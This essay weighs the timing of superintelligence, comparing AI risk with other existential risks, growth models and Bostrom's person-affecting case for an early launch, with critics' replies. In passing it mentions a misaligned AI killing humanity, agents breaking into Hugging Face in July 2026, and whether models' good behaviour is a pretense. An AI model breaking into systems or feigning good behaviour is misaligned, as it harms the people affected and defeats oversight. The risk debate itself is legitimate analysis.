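OpenAI has since promised some restraint. "An Alien Mind," an essay that Fortune (2026) attributed to OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for extreme caution in September 2026. Pachocki wrote that OpenAI would "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed," but that broader interventions were necessary. If OpenAI holds back its largest training runs while its data centers keep growing, it will have more unused capacity for the next run. To prevent a jump when it resumes scaling, it would have to increase the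 size of its training runs gradually or also limit the growth of its computing power.

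## The case from other existential risks

Nuclear war, engineered pandemics and other dangers besides AI could end civilization, and a superintelligence that did what people intended might remove most of them. On this argument, every year without such an AI leaves humanity exposed to these dangers, and a long wait may mean facing several dangerous inventions without its help. The argument depends on how large the other dangers are compared with the danger of building superintelligence before people know how to control it. It doesn't depend on rivals or takeoff speed.

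### The order of arrival

Bostrom argued for developing superintelligence before molecular nanotechnology because it could help people handle what came later. Suppose, with invented numbers, that advanced biotechnology and nanotechnology each carry a 3 percent chance of existential catastrophe and superintelligence carries a 10 percent chance. If superintelligence comes first and removes the other two dangers, the total risk is 10 percent. If it comes last, humanity has to survive all three transitions, and the total risk is about 15 percent.

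McAleese calls bringing AI forward for this reason a "reordering" strategy, and points out that it leaves less time to make AI safe. In the example, developing superintelligence last is still better if the extra time cuts the risk from superintelligence from 10 percent to less than about 4.3 percent.

Governments could also change the order by slowing the riskiest work in biotechnology and nanotechnology, which would put AI ahead of them without bringing it any closer. Some inventions might be worth having before superintelligence. McAleese, following Bostrom, gives the example of genetically enhancing human intelligence. Smarter researchers could help safety more than capability, because aligning superintelligence may take foresight and mathematical ability, while developers might build it by trial and error. But McAleese doubts that a first generation of enhanced researchers would grow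 up in time.

### McAleese's comparison

To compare AI with the other dangers, McAleese had to estimate the risk from superintelligence if somebody built it immediately, in 2022. He thought the risk might be 90 percent or more if nobody had worked on alignment. The philosopher Toby Ord had estimated in *The Precipice* (2020) that AI had a 10 percent chance of causing an existential catastrophe within a century, but that estimate assumed a serious effort to prevent one. McAleese settled on 50 percent, between the two. He then guessed that each year of alignment research would lower the risk by one percentage point, so the problem would take about fifty years to solve.

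For the other dangers he used Ord's estimates, which the last column spreads evenly over the century:

| Danger | Chance of existential catastrophe in a century | Percentage points per year |
|---|---|---|
| Asteroids, supervolcanoes and other natural events | 1 in 10,000 | 0.0001 |
| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 | 0.0001 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | 0.001 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | 0.001 |
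| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 | 0.001 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | 0.033 |
| Unforeseen human-made dangers | 1 in 30 | 0.033 |
| Other human-made dangers | 1 in 50 | 0.02 |

The first five are state risks. Together they add about 0.003 percentage points of risk a year, roughly a three-hundredth of the reduction McAleese expects from a year of alignment research. He concludes that if these were the only other dangers, humanity could delay superintelligence for a thousand years without accumulating much risk. By his figures, waiting that long would add about 3 percentage points of risk, and all of the benefit would come in the first fifty years.

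The last three rows are mostly step risks from future technologies, and they add up to about 8 percent a century. McAleese notes that this is close to Ord's 10 percent for AI, but he doesn't conclude whether hastening AI would reduce the total risk. He writes that it might if the other step risks are larger than AI risk or growing.

But a one-year delay exposes humanity to only one more year of these dangers. If the risk of 8 percent a century is spread evenly, that year adds about 0.08 percentage points, roughly a twelfth of the one point that McAleese expects to gain by waiting. Including the state risks raises the added risk to only about 0.083 points, so on his assumptions the benefit of waiting is much larger than the added risk.

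Two things could change this result. First, the other risks might be concentrated in the near future. If the whole 8 percent fell within the next eight years, a year's delay during that time would add about as much risk as it removed. Second, safety research might be much slower than McAleese guessed. If the other risks were evenly spread, hastening AI would reduce total risk only if alignment improved by less than 0.083 points a year, a rate at which the problem would take six centuries to solve. McAleese's guess of one point a year would have to be twelve times too high.

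A steady one point a year is also unrealistic, because researchers usually solve the easy problems first. Suppose instead that each year of work removes a fixed fraction *k* of whatever AI risk remains, and that other dangers have a chance *h* of ending civilization each year. If the remaining AI risk is *R*, another year of waiting lowers it by *k* × *R*. The wait costs *h* × (1 − *R*), since a catastrophe in the meantime only matters to the comparison if the AI would otherwise have turned out well. The two are equal when

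*R* = *h* / (*h* + *k*),

and that is the best time to build. Starting from McAleese's 50 percent, the waits are:

| Yearly risk from other dangers (*h*) | Research removes 2% of AI risk a year | Research removes 10% a year |
|---|---|---|
| **0.083%** | Wait about 126 years, until AI risk is 4% | Wait 41 years, until it is 0.8% |
| **1%** | Wait 20 years, until it is 33% | Wait 17 years, until it is 9% |
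| **2%** | Build at once, at 50% | Wait 11 years, until it is 17% |

Even if the other dangers were twelve times as large as Ord thought, the best wait would be about two decades in both columns. But a government may be thinking of its own survival rather than humanity's. If it sees a 2 percent chance each year of being destroyed in a war, it could accept a 50 percent risk from superintelligence, even though humanity as a whole would do better to wait more than a century.

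McAleese also notes that a war between great powers could make AI itself more dangerous, by ending cooperation and pushing governments to take risks with new technology. The table of Ord's estimates leaves out this effect because it includes only wars that are existential catastrophes in themselves. Smaller nuclear wars are much more likely. In a 2024 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert gave a 5 percent chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than ten million people by 2045, or about 0.24 percent a year. If such a war raised the risk from AI by ten percentage points, the chance of one would add another 0.024 points of existential risk for each year of delay. That is more than all the state risks in the table, but far less than one point.

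### What other forecasters think

Ord published his estimates in 2020, before AI chatbots were widely used and before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. By 2024, he thought the risk from climate change had fallen and the risk from nuclear weapons had risen. Neither change would affect the comparison much, since both risks are much smaller than the risk from engineered pandemics.

Other people's estimates differ greatly from Ord's. In 2022, the same institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which specialists and "superforecasters," people who had done unusually well at predicting world events, debated and then gave their estimates. The table compares Ord's chances of existential catastrophe within a century with the tournament's median chances of human extinction by 2100. Extinction is a narrower outcome, so the tournament's figures should be somewhat lower.

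| | Ord | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AI** | 10% | 3% | 0.38% |
| **Engineered pandemics** | 3.3% | 1% | 0.01% |
| **Nuclear war** | 0.1% | 0.55% | 0.07% |
| **Share of AI risk that a year's wait must remove to be worthwhile** | 0.34% | 0.66% | 0.28% |

The last row divides the yearly risk from pandemics and nuclear war by the total risk from AI. Ord's estimate for engineered pandemics is more than three hundred times the superforecasters', yet the results in all three columns are nearly the same, because people who worry less about pandemics also worry less about AI. A year's delay is worthwhile if it removes at least about 0.25 to 0.67 percent of the risk from AI, depending on the column. Including Ord's unforeseen and other human-made risks raises this minimum to about 0.8 percent. McAleese guesses that a year's delay would remove one point out of 50, or 2 percent.

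These comparisons are rough because the AI estimates already allow for some future safety work and for the possibility that nobody builds superintelligence this century. They still suggest that arguing about the absolute size of each risk is less useful than it seems. Someone who wants to hasten AI because of other existential risks has to believe that those risks are unusually large *relative to* the risk from AI, or that waiting does almost nothing for safety.

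### Growth as a way out of danger

Economists have developed a more general version of the argument, about technology as a whole. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, suppose that each level of technology carries some yearly risk of catastrophe. (Leopold Aschenbrenner is also the author of the best-known case for racing China.) If *δ*(*A*) is the yearly risk at technology level *A*, and *v* is the speed at which technology passes through that level, the total risk is the sum over all levels of

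*δ*(*A*) / *v*.

If the yearly risk of catastrophe is added up over all time, civilization's chance of surviving is e raised to the power of minus that total. Moving twice as fast through a dangerous range of technology halves the time spent there, and so halves the risk from that range. This holds even if the next level is more dangerous than the present one, since humanity has to pass through it sooner or later. Stopping is the worst choice, because any constant yearly risk eventually makes catastrophe nearly certain. For example, life might have been safer in 1924, but a world sent back to that year would have to live through the nuclear standoffs again. If it repeated the century often enough, one of them would presumably end in disaster.

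Faster growth helps only if technology eventually becomes safe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think it may, because rich societies are willing to give up more for safety. When people are poor, they value extra consumption highly and accept dangerous technologies. As they get richer, they value extra income less and their lives more, so they spend more on protection. Risk therefore rises and then falls, as some economists believe pollution does during industrialization, and faster growth brings the safe period sooner.

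In the worked example, the yearly risk is 0.1 percent today and civilization has about a 65 percent chance of long-term survival. Jumping ten years ahead raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points, or roughly 0.07 points for each year gained. The parameters are only illustrative, but the gain per year happens to be close to the 0.083 points from Ord's estimates. A small increase in the danger from AI would cancel it.

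The first version of the model covers only state risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also consider transition risk, their term for what this debate calls step risk. Suppose that the yearly danger from new inventions is proportional to *v* raised to some power *ζ*. Since faster progress also takes less time to cover the same ground, the risk of getting from one level to another is proportional to

*v*^(*ζ* − 1).

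If *ζ* is 1, each invention is equally dangerous whenever it arrives, and speed makes no difference. If *ζ* is 2, going twice as fast doubles the risk. A value above 1 seems plausible for AI, because developers who hurry have less time to learn from one system before they build the next.

Safety spending can raise the limit on *ζ*. If society responds in the best possible way and has already begun to sacrifice some consumption for safety, a brief speed-up lowers transition risk as long as *ζ* is below 1 + *β*/(*γ* − 1). *β* measures how strongly such sacrifices reduce the danger, and *γ* measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. If both equal 2, the limit is 3 instead of 1. But this result depends on one safety measure covering many experiments at once, as monitoring sewage for new viruses does. Trammell and Aschenbrenner admit that this isn't true of protective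 equipment that every laboratory has to buy for itself.

A revised version, *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025), appeared a year later. In the abstract, Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the growth rate that minimizes risk "is typically positive and may easily be high." *Strategy* (2026), a post on the business blog 2PM, quotes a passage from the new text confirming that bringing dangerous experiments forward "leaves cumulative risk unchanged," and that faster growth raises that risk if danger rises more than proportionally with the rate of experimentation. 2PM nevertheless tells executives that speed is the only way to reduce exposure, which doesn't follow. If the safest growth rate is above zero, stopping forever is a mistake, but the safest rate could still be well below today's.

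The model is also hard to apply to AI, because its result is about speeding up *everything* that affects risk by the same amount. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which technology accelerates while safety policies improve at their old pace, and the chance of survival falls to zero. Hastening AI is similarly uneven unless alignment research and government speed up with it. The newsletter essay *AI acceleration* nonetheless cites the model as a reason for faster AI, and suggests that slowing AI down may be the biggest risk of all.

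For the same reason, the growth argument and the order-of-arrival argument don't reinforce each other. The growth model assumes that all technologies advance together, so AI doesn't advance relative to engineered pathogens or nanotechnology. If AI does overtake them, as the order-of-arrival argument requires, the model's reassuring result no longer applies.

The philosopher David Thorstad has raised other objections to an earlier version of the model. According to a summary of his paper *High Risk, Low Reward*, he thinks the worst dangers come from technology rather than consumption, so it isn't clear that cutting consumption would reduce them. He also doubts that more work on safety would be enough, or that real societies would respond as well as the model assumes. Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe the newer model, in which technology drives the danger, survives his criticism. They concede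 the point about policy, and say a severe and lasting policy failure could reverse their result.

Ord makes a different objection in Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress*. Suppose life has a quality of 1 today and will have reached 100 by the time humanity ends. If the end has a fixed date, as it might with an asteroid, advancing all progress by a year replaces a year at 1 with a year at 100, a gain of 99. If humanity instead ends because of something it invents, advancing progress also brings the invention and the end forward by a year, so people lose a year at 1 and gain nothing in return. Even *A longtermist case for advancing technological progress*, which defends faster progress, calls this argument powerful.

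Ord estimates that most of the danger comes from technologies that don't exist yet. Speeding up science in general would bring those dangers forward along with the cures. He therefore recommends either finding out how progress and extinction are connected or trying to speed up some kinds of progress relative to others.

### Whether the other dangers are separate from AI

If AI does much of the world's research, the other dangers will arrive with it, but McAleese's comparison and the order-of-arrival argument both treat AI and engineered pandemics as separate dangers.

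MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, expect AI to compress a century of technological progress into less than a decade. They calculate that this would take a roughly 600-fold increase in the world's research effort over ten years. In their conservative scenario, once AI matches human researchers, research effort grows about ten-million-fold over the following decade. Slow experiments and scarce equipment would hold some fields back, but they still think a century in a decade is more likely than not. Among the results could be:

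- *Biological weapons.* Cheaper gene synthesis and expert guidance from AI would let more people design pathogens that spread fast, stay hidden for a long time and kill nearly everyone they infect.
- *Drone swarms.* One lethal drone the size of a beetle for every person on Earth would fit inside a large aircraft hangar.
- *Nuclear arsenals.* Robots that build factories could expand industry by orders of magnitude, and a country could use some of that capacity to build many more warheads.
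- *Atomically precise manufacturing.* Machines that assemble objects molecule by molecule could make medicines and computer chips, but also any of the weapons above.

MacAskill and Moorhouse think such an explosion of technology would significantly raise the yearly risk of global catastrophe "for many years." If so, hastening AI would bring several dangerous transitions forward and closer together. The order-of-arrival argument then holds only if an aligned superintelligence is ready to help with each one, and MacAskill and Moorhouse expect some of the challenges to come before it is ready.

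They also give a reason to think that fast transitions are more dangerous than slow ones. In a thought experiment, they run the century after 1925 at ten times its real speed. The first atomic bomb falls on Hiroshima three months after the Manhattan Project begins, there is more than one nuclear close call a year, and the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours. In the simplest growth model, a Cold War one-tenth as long carries one-tenth of the risk. But people would still think and negotiate at their normal speed. Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the American deliberations over Cuba, believed that a decision made within 24 hours would have been "filled with far more risks." If hurried decisions are more than ten times worse, the compressed Cold War is more dangerous than the real one.

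AI seems likely to add danger soonest in biology. In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked specialists to estimate the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. Their median estimate was 0.3 percent, rising to 1.5 percent if AI could match a team of top virologists at solving laboratory problems. Tests from around the same time suggested that one model already could. Such an epidemic would be far short of an existential catastrophe, but the estimates suggest that other risks may not stay at Ord's level while humanity waits.

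If the existential risk from engineered pandemics also rises fivefold once AI reaches that point, it would go from 0.033 to about 0.17 percentage points a year until an aligned superintelligence or some other defense brought it down again. A five-year takeoff would then carry about 0.8 percentage points of pandemic risk, compared with 0.06 for one lasting 4.5 months. This counts against the slow takeoff that the overhang argument supports, though a slow takeoff is still the better choice if it reduces the risk from AI itself by more than a percentage point.

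Mirror bacteria are another example. They would be built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary life, and natural immune systems would have little defense against them. The scientists who raised the alarm in December 2024 thought nobody could make them for at least a decade, and wanted the world to use that time to decide not to make them. AI that speeds up biology tenfold could shorten a decade to a year.

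### Speeding up protection instead

People who fear engineered pandemics could also work directly on defenses against them. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest installing far-ultraviolet lamps to disinfect indoor air, stockpiling advanced protective equipment and building systems that detect and track new pathogens. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think that supporting vaccines and discouraging technologies that make pathogens easier to engineer may reduce pandemic risk more than changing the pace of research as a whole.

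The possible gains are large compared with those from haste. If such measures halved Ord's risk of an engineered pandemic, they would remove about 1.7 percentage points over the century, about the same reduction as bringing forward a perfectly safe superintelligence by twenty years. The measures would also work whether superintelligence arrived early or late, and they would give some protection against a misaligned AI that tried to use a pathogen. In the Forecasting Research Institute's study, specialists thought that safeguards on AI models, together with mandatory screening of orders for synthetic DNA, would bring the yearly chance of a major human-caused epidemic back down from 1.5 percent to 0.4 percent.

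Protective technology also makes waiting safer. McAleese argues that if governments slowed every risky technology and sped up the protective ones, humanity could delay superintelligence without facing nanotechnology or synthetic biology unprepared, though he admits this would take a great deal of coordination. The mathematician John von Neumann thought that prohibiting technologies was contrary to the whole spirit of the industrial age, so people could only adapt as they went along. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) counters that if AI is about to transform the world, steering technology for even a few years could be valuable.

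Defense is harder against some dangers than others. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that a swarm of drones is currently much cheaper to build than to stop. AI surveillance might catch bioterrorists before they act, but it would also help dictators find dissidents. A superintelligence that ended the risk of terrorism this way might therefore create another kind of catastrophe.

The best reply for advocates of haste is that a superintelligence could respond to dangers nobody has foreseen. People cannot stockpile equipment against a weapon they have not imagined. Ord's "unforeseen" and "other" categories make up more than half of the 8 percent in McAleese's comparison, or about 0.05 percentage points a year. Even if superintelligence were the only possible defense against these dangers, a year's delay would be worthwhile if it reduced the risk from superintelligence by more than that.

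## The case from the lives of people now living

Comparing AI with other existential risks counts only disasters that would end humanity's prospects, so it leaves out the roughly 170,000 people who die every day of disease, aging and other causes. On the person-affecting view, which counts only existing people, these deaths are the main reason to hurry. If a superintelligence could cure aging, delaying it by a year would deprive about 62 million people of the chance of a much longer life.

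This changes the arithmetic a great deal. On Ord's estimates, dangers other than AI add about 0.083 percentage points of existential risk a year. A person with 40 years left has about a 2.5 percent chance of dying each year, which is thirty times as high. Suppose that research removes a tenth of the remaining AI risk each year. Under the earlier formula for the best time to build, *h* / (*h* + *k*), humanity as a whole should wait until the risk from AI falls to 0.8 percent. A person who faces a yearly danger of 2.5 percent should wait only until it falls to 20 percent.

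*A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (Binder 2021) argues that because selfish actors who value their own survival should take bigger gambles than humanity as a whole, spreading safety techniques might not always reduce existential risk. For example, a government that accepts a risk of up to 20 percent would not launch a system with a 60 percent chance of killing everyone, but would launch it once better techniques cut that chance to 20 percent.

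*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) gives the most detailed version of the argument. Bostrom compares superintelligence to "risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal." The paper surprised people who knew him for *Astronomical Waste*, which justified enormous delays for the sake of future generations.

### Launch now or never

In the simplest model, people either launch superintelligence immediately or never do. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left, roughly the world's life expectancy at birth (73) minus its median age (a little over 30). With it, Bostrom assumes that medicine would keep everyone's yearly chance of dying at about 0.07 percent, the rate for healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries. At that rate people would live another 1,400 years on average. If the launch has a probability *x* of killing everyone at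 once, it raises life expectancy when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40.

So *x* has to be below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 percent.

The limit is lower if superintelligence does less for medicine. If it added only 20 years, people should accept a risk of up to 33 percent, or 67 percent if life also became twice as good. In general, launching immediately is better when

*x* < 1 − (*q*₀ × *m*₁) / (*q*₁ × *m*₀),

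where *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the yearly death rates before and after the launch, and *q*₀ and *q*₁ are the quality of life before and after.

### Waiting for a safer launch

Nobody has to choose between now and never, and a 97 percent risk is a bad bet if waiting a few years would halve it. In the second model, safety research removes a fixed fraction of the remaining risk each year while people go on dying at the usual rate. Expected life is longest if the launch takes place when the risk has fallen to

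(*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*),

where *r* is the rate of safety progress, expressed as a continuous rate. If research removes 10 percent of the risk each year, that level is 19 percent. It is 3 percent if research removes half the risk each year, and 69 percent if research removes only 1 percent. Part of the table of best waiting times in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* reads:

| Risk removed each year | Initial risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
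|---|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | Launch at once | Launch at once | Launch at once | Launch at once |
| **1%** | Launch at once | Launch at once | Launch at once | 14.3 years |
| **10%** | Launch at once | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| **50%** | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| **90%** | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The waits are short when safety research is either very fast or very slow, because fast research soon finishes most of the safety work, and when research is slow, waiting achieves little while people die. The waits are longest when the initial risk is high and progress is fairly slow.

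### Impatience, better lives and caution

Bostrom then adds three complications, each on top of the last. The first is discounting, which means caring less about a year of life the further off it is. Discounting removes most of the value of the centuries that superintelligence might add, but it barely reduces the weight of the danger of dying at the launch, so the best launch date moves later. The second is quality of life. If life after the launch is twice as good as life now, the best date moves earlier.

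The third is the diminishing value of extra years. Few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining life or killed them immediately, which suggests that they value the second forty years less than the first. This moves the best date later again. The table follows three cases through these changes:

| | Initial risk 20%, research removes 10% a year | Initial risk 50%, research removes 10% a year | Initial risk 80%, research removes 1% a year |
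|---|---|---|---|
| **Counting years of life only** | 8 months | 9.4 years | 14.3 years |
| **With a 3% yearly discount** | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 75.8 years |
| **And life twice as good afterward** | Launch at once | 6.7 years | 27.1 years |
| **And diminishing value of extra years** | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 31.7 years |

Bostrom concludes that such changes shift the best date, but that delays should still usually be modest. That is fair for the first two cases, but in the third, a 3 percent discount alone lengthens the wait from 14 years to 76, longer than most people now alive will live. Someone who both thinks AI is very dangerous and expects safety research to be slow can therefore favor a long delay for purely selfish reasons.

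The prospect of a better life after the launch strengthens the case for haste only to a limited extent. Even if that life were infinitely good, with a 3 percent discount rate and research removing 10 percent of the risk a year, it would be better to wait as long as the risk was above 34 percent. This is because a better future also makes it more important to survive to see it, and a failed launch would kill people before they could. When the improvement in quality of life is large, discounting can also start to favor haste, because impatient people dislike waiting for the better life.

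In the last row of the table, the best launch dates still carry an 18, 21 or 58 percent chance of killing everyone. The correction for diminishing value is mild. Bostrom takes it from health economics studies, which imply that someone would accept up to a 40 percent chance of immediate death to double their remaining life (measured in discounted, quality-adjusted years). Anyone who would refuse that bet at a 10 percent chance of death should want a later launch than the table shows.

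### Who gains from an early launch

The average of 40 years combines old and young people, whose interests conflict. Suppose the initial risk is 50 percent and research removes 10 percent of the remaining risk each year. The second model's formula then implies that someone with ten years left to live should want to launch in about four months, at a risk of 48 percent, while someone with sixty years left should want to wait almost 13 years, until the risk is 13 percent.

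People who are sick, poor or miserable also have less to lose and more to gain. Many philosophers think a benefit matters more when it goes to someone who is worse off, a view called prioritarianism. Bostrom argues that this favors an earlier launch, partly because people in poor countries have fewer years left on average than people in rich ones, even though poor countries have younger populations.

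The conclusion depends on who counts as worse off. If a person has had a full life by about seventy and gains little from living longer, the young have the stronger claim, and the best date moves much later. Bostrom rejects this idea because old age today usually comes with illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might cure. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. This shows that very old people value their lives highly, but not that they would risk their grandchildren's lives to live longer.

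### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

Nobody can launch superintelligence today, so Bostrom divides the wait into the time before developers have the capability and a deliberate pause between getting it and deploying it widely. He expects the pause to be more useful because researchers could examine the real system and use it in their work. In his main scenarios, safety research removes risk at a rate of 70 percent a year for the first 0.3 years of the pause and 25 percent a year for the next year. The rate then falls to 5 or 10 percent a year, and five years later to 2 percent.

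With these figures, a pause of 1.3 years removes nearly half the risk. Pausing for five more years, at 5 percent a year, would remove less than a quarter of the remaining risk. The best pause is therefore often exactly 1.3 years. If people could also choose when the capability arrives, they would often do best to get it as soon as possible and then pause, which Bostrom calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth."

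The advice works only if the pause actually happens. Take his scenario in which the capability is five years away, safety research removes 5 percent of the risk a year until then, and the risk today is 50 percent. His figures give the following results, if we count everyone who dies of other causes during the wait:

| | Risk at launch | Chance that an average person lives to benefit |
|---|---|---|
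| **Capability now, then a 1.3-year pause** | 26% | 72% |
| **Capability in five years, then a 1.3-year pause** | 20% | 68% |
| **Capability now, no pause** | 50% | 50% |
| **Capability in five years, no pause** | 39% | 54% |

Hurrying is better only with the pause, so if the pause is equally likely on both paths, hurrying is worthwhile only if the chance of pausing is above about 55 percent. Bostrom likes the idea of a leading developer using its lead to take extra precautions, since this needs no regulator and ends by itself when a rival catches up. But he notes that any lead is now only a few months, which is too short for a pause of 1.3 years unless rivals join in.

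He also considers a case in which nobody knows how dangerous the system is, and researchers test it each time their work has cut the risk by another 20 percent. The best policy is then to launch early if the system keeps passing and to hold back if it keeps failing, so tests help only if the people in charge are willing to act on a bad result. In one scenario, testing lengthens the average wait from 3.9 years to about 5 and lowers the risk at launch from 22.9 to 20.6 percent. In another, it shortens the wait by two years and slightly raises the risk.

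### Pauses that do harm

A pause can also go wrong in ways that the models don't include. Bostrom worries that a pause that came too early would look pointless and make people less willing to pause again when it mattered. A ban in one country could move the work to less careful developers elsewhere, and an exemption for national security could move it into the military. He also warns that enforcing a worldwide ban might require a powerful system of control, that a temporary ban could become permanent, and that a pause could create an overhang.

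He therefore thinks a government moratorium is riskier than a leader using up its own lead, and a worldwide ban riskier still in some respects, because AI development could not continue anywhere. But he is open to a limited agreement if American and Chinese projects are equally advanced when dangerous systems are about to appear. Both sides could pause large training runs for a fixed period, perhaps with inspectors confirming that their biggest data centers are idle.

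These are reasons to design a pause carefully, and some of them have weakened. One reader replied that a pause might well have looked pointless in 2023 but was unlikely to in 2026. Bostrom also doesn't list the ways haste can go wrong, such as a developer arriving early and finding that it can't stop.

### Objections to the measure

The models leave out future generations and what Bostrom calls arcane considerations, such as aliens, the moral status of digital minds and the possibility that we live in a simulation. He writes that the analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. In the discussion under the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he added that he wouldn't endorse the person-affecting view all things considered. He thinks it may be part of a more plausible view, and that ethics may be so complicated that we need to study it one part at a time.

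Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, calls this a kind of deniability clause. He blames Bostrom for publishing the case for speed first and leaving the case from humanity's future for later, when policymakers may already have acted on the first. In reply to a similar complaint, Bostrom accepted that people might well quote the paper to support more than it shows.

Häggström also objects that the paper doesn't discuss consent. He would want at least a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone builds superintelligence. Bostrom told another critic that one can study how a choice affects people's interests without deciding who should make it. That is a fair defense of the analysis, but it weakens the comparison with surgery, because a patient can refuse an operation, whereas a launch exposes everyone to the same risk, including the young people for whom the model gives a later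 launch date.

Another critic started from a footnote in which Bostrom says the risk of catastrophe can also be read as the expected *fraction* of people who die. The critic imagined an offer to kill 97 percent of humanity for certain and extend the lives of the other 3 percent to 1,400 years. Most people would find this monstrous, but in the simplest model it is exactly as good as a gamble with a 97 percent chance of killing everyone and a 3 percent chance of giving everyone the longer life. It is arguably better than the gamble, because the survivors could have descendants. The critic concluded that anyone who rejects the massacre and cares even slightly about the future should reject the gamble too.

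Bostrom replied that the simplest model shows only when life expectancy rises, not which risks are acceptable, and that his later models include more of the relevant considerations. He added that killing people may differ morally from allowing technology to continue, and that the massacre would leave the survivors and the dead with very unequal lives. But the critic's point also applies to the later models, with smaller numbers. If the initial risk is 50 percent and research removes 5 percent of it a year, people in the second model launch once the risk falls to 32 percent, which corresponds to killing almost a third of humanity to benefit the rest. Bostrom's distinction between killing and allowing also does little to excuse the developers, because they would launch the system themselves.

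A simpler objection is that living people want more than long and pleasant lives for themselves. They also want their children to flourish and the world to continue. Bostrom answers that a grandmother may accept a later launch for her grandchildren's sake, while they may want an earlier one for hers. Concern for living relatives could therefore roughly cancel out, but no similar concern offsets the wish for humanity to survive. He left that wish for a separate analysis of existential risk, which he said he might never write.

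Even a weak preference of this kind changes the answer. One reader altered the second model by assuming that people would give up 10 percent of their own life expectancy for the sake of future generations. If the initial risk is 50 percent and research removes 10 percent of the remaining risk each year, that sacrifice allows a wait of almost 20 years instead of 9.4. The risk at launch falls from 19 percent to about 6 percent.

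It is less clear whether people have such a preference. Bostrom's critics cited policies on climate change and nuclear waste, which look decades or centuries ahead. His defenders cited falling birth rates and a survey in which participants didn't find human extinction uniquely bad. Bostrom thinks governments act more as if they wanted to benefit their present citizens than all possible future people. Still, almost everyone who cares less about strangers a thousand years from now cares whether anyone will be alive then.

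The models also treat death as the worst possible outcome and assume that everyone shares in the longer lives. Several readers feared that powerful people might use superintelligence to dominate everyone else permanently, which could be worse than dying. Others asked why superintelligence should be the only route to a long life. Bostrom acknowledges that a breakthrough against aging could justify a much longer wait, perhaps 50 years if medicine were about to cut age-related decline by 90 percent. But he tests this possibility separately and gives it no probability in the main results, which biases them toward haste.

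### An argument against counting the far future

Bostrom only sets future generations aside, while a writer who favors acceleration argued in an online essay that they shouldn't decide the question at all. *Astronomical Waste* is about losing the whole future, as might happen if an asteroid destroyed all complex life. The writer argues that a rogue AI that killed humanity would presumably go on to build its own civilization and might settle space, so the universe would not stay empty, though the loss would be terrible for the eight billion people alive. The writer concludes that we should weigh their deaths against the lives that AI could save, and that any AI powerful enough to kill everyone should also be powerful enough to cure diseases.

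The writer would accept a year's delay to reduce the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but not a decade's delay to reduce it by one. Arithmetic supports both judgments. In a population of eight billion, one percentage point of extinction risk equals 80 million expected deaths, while about 620 million people would die during a ten-year delay at today's death rate. If an aligned superintelligence would quickly prevent nearly all deaths, a year's delay saves lives overall only if it lowers the risk by at least 0.78 percentage points. McAleese's guess of one point a year is just above that threshold, but it is twelve times the reduction needed if only humanity's survival counts.

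The argument about replacement is weaker than the arithmetic. An AI civilization might have no conscious minds, or it might pursue goals that nobody today would consider worthwhile. The writer thinks that doubts about machine consciousness rest on confusion, but even a conscious civilization could be much worse than a human one. The essay therefore also relies on the claim that nobody can predict the effects of a policy over billions of years. That is true of most policies, but if humans go extinct, it is certain that there will be no more people.

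The writer also expects delay to achieve little. Aircraft, elevators and anesthesia became safer because people used them, found the faults and fixed them. The writer sees no evidence that the good behavior of current models is a pretense. Learning from use only works if people survive the failures. They survived one in July 2026, when agents broke into Hugging Face, but it also showed that good behavior in ordinary conversations doesn't guarantee good behavior when agents work unsupervised.

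### How much risk growth is worth

In "The A.I. Dilemma" (2024), the economist Charles Jones asks how long a planner who wants to maximize total well-being should use an AI that speeds up economic growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. According to Bostrom's summary, the answer depends heavily on how quickly extra income loses its value as people get richer, and the planner should tolerate far more risk if AI also reduces mortality.

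A simplified example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose that a year of life at today's income is worth 6 points and death is worth nothing. In one version, the value of income grows with its logarithm, so each tenfold increase adds about 2.3 points. In the other, it levels off, so a tenfold increase adds 0.9 points and no increase can add more than 1. The highest risks of extinction worth accepting in a single gamble are then:

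| What AI provides | Value grows with the logarithm of income | Value levels off |
|---|---|---|
| **Ten times the income** | 28% | 13% |
| **Unlimited income** | Anything below 100% | 14% |
| **Twice the lifespan, same income** | 50% | 50% |
| **Ten times the income and twice the lifespan** | 64% | 57% |

If AI brings only wealth, people whose needs are nearly met should accept only small risks to get it, however much wealth it brings. People who need money more could reasonably accept larger ones. If AI also lengthens lives, the two groups should nearly agree on how much risk to accept, because an extra year of life is worth about as much to someone who has little use for more money as to someone who needs it.

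Jones's earlier work, like Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, relies on people valuing safety more as they get richer. In 2007, he and Robert Hall used this to explain why people spend a growing share of their income on health. In 2016, he argued that the best course may therefore be to restrain growth or redirect innovation toward saving lives, depending on how fast the value of extra income falls.

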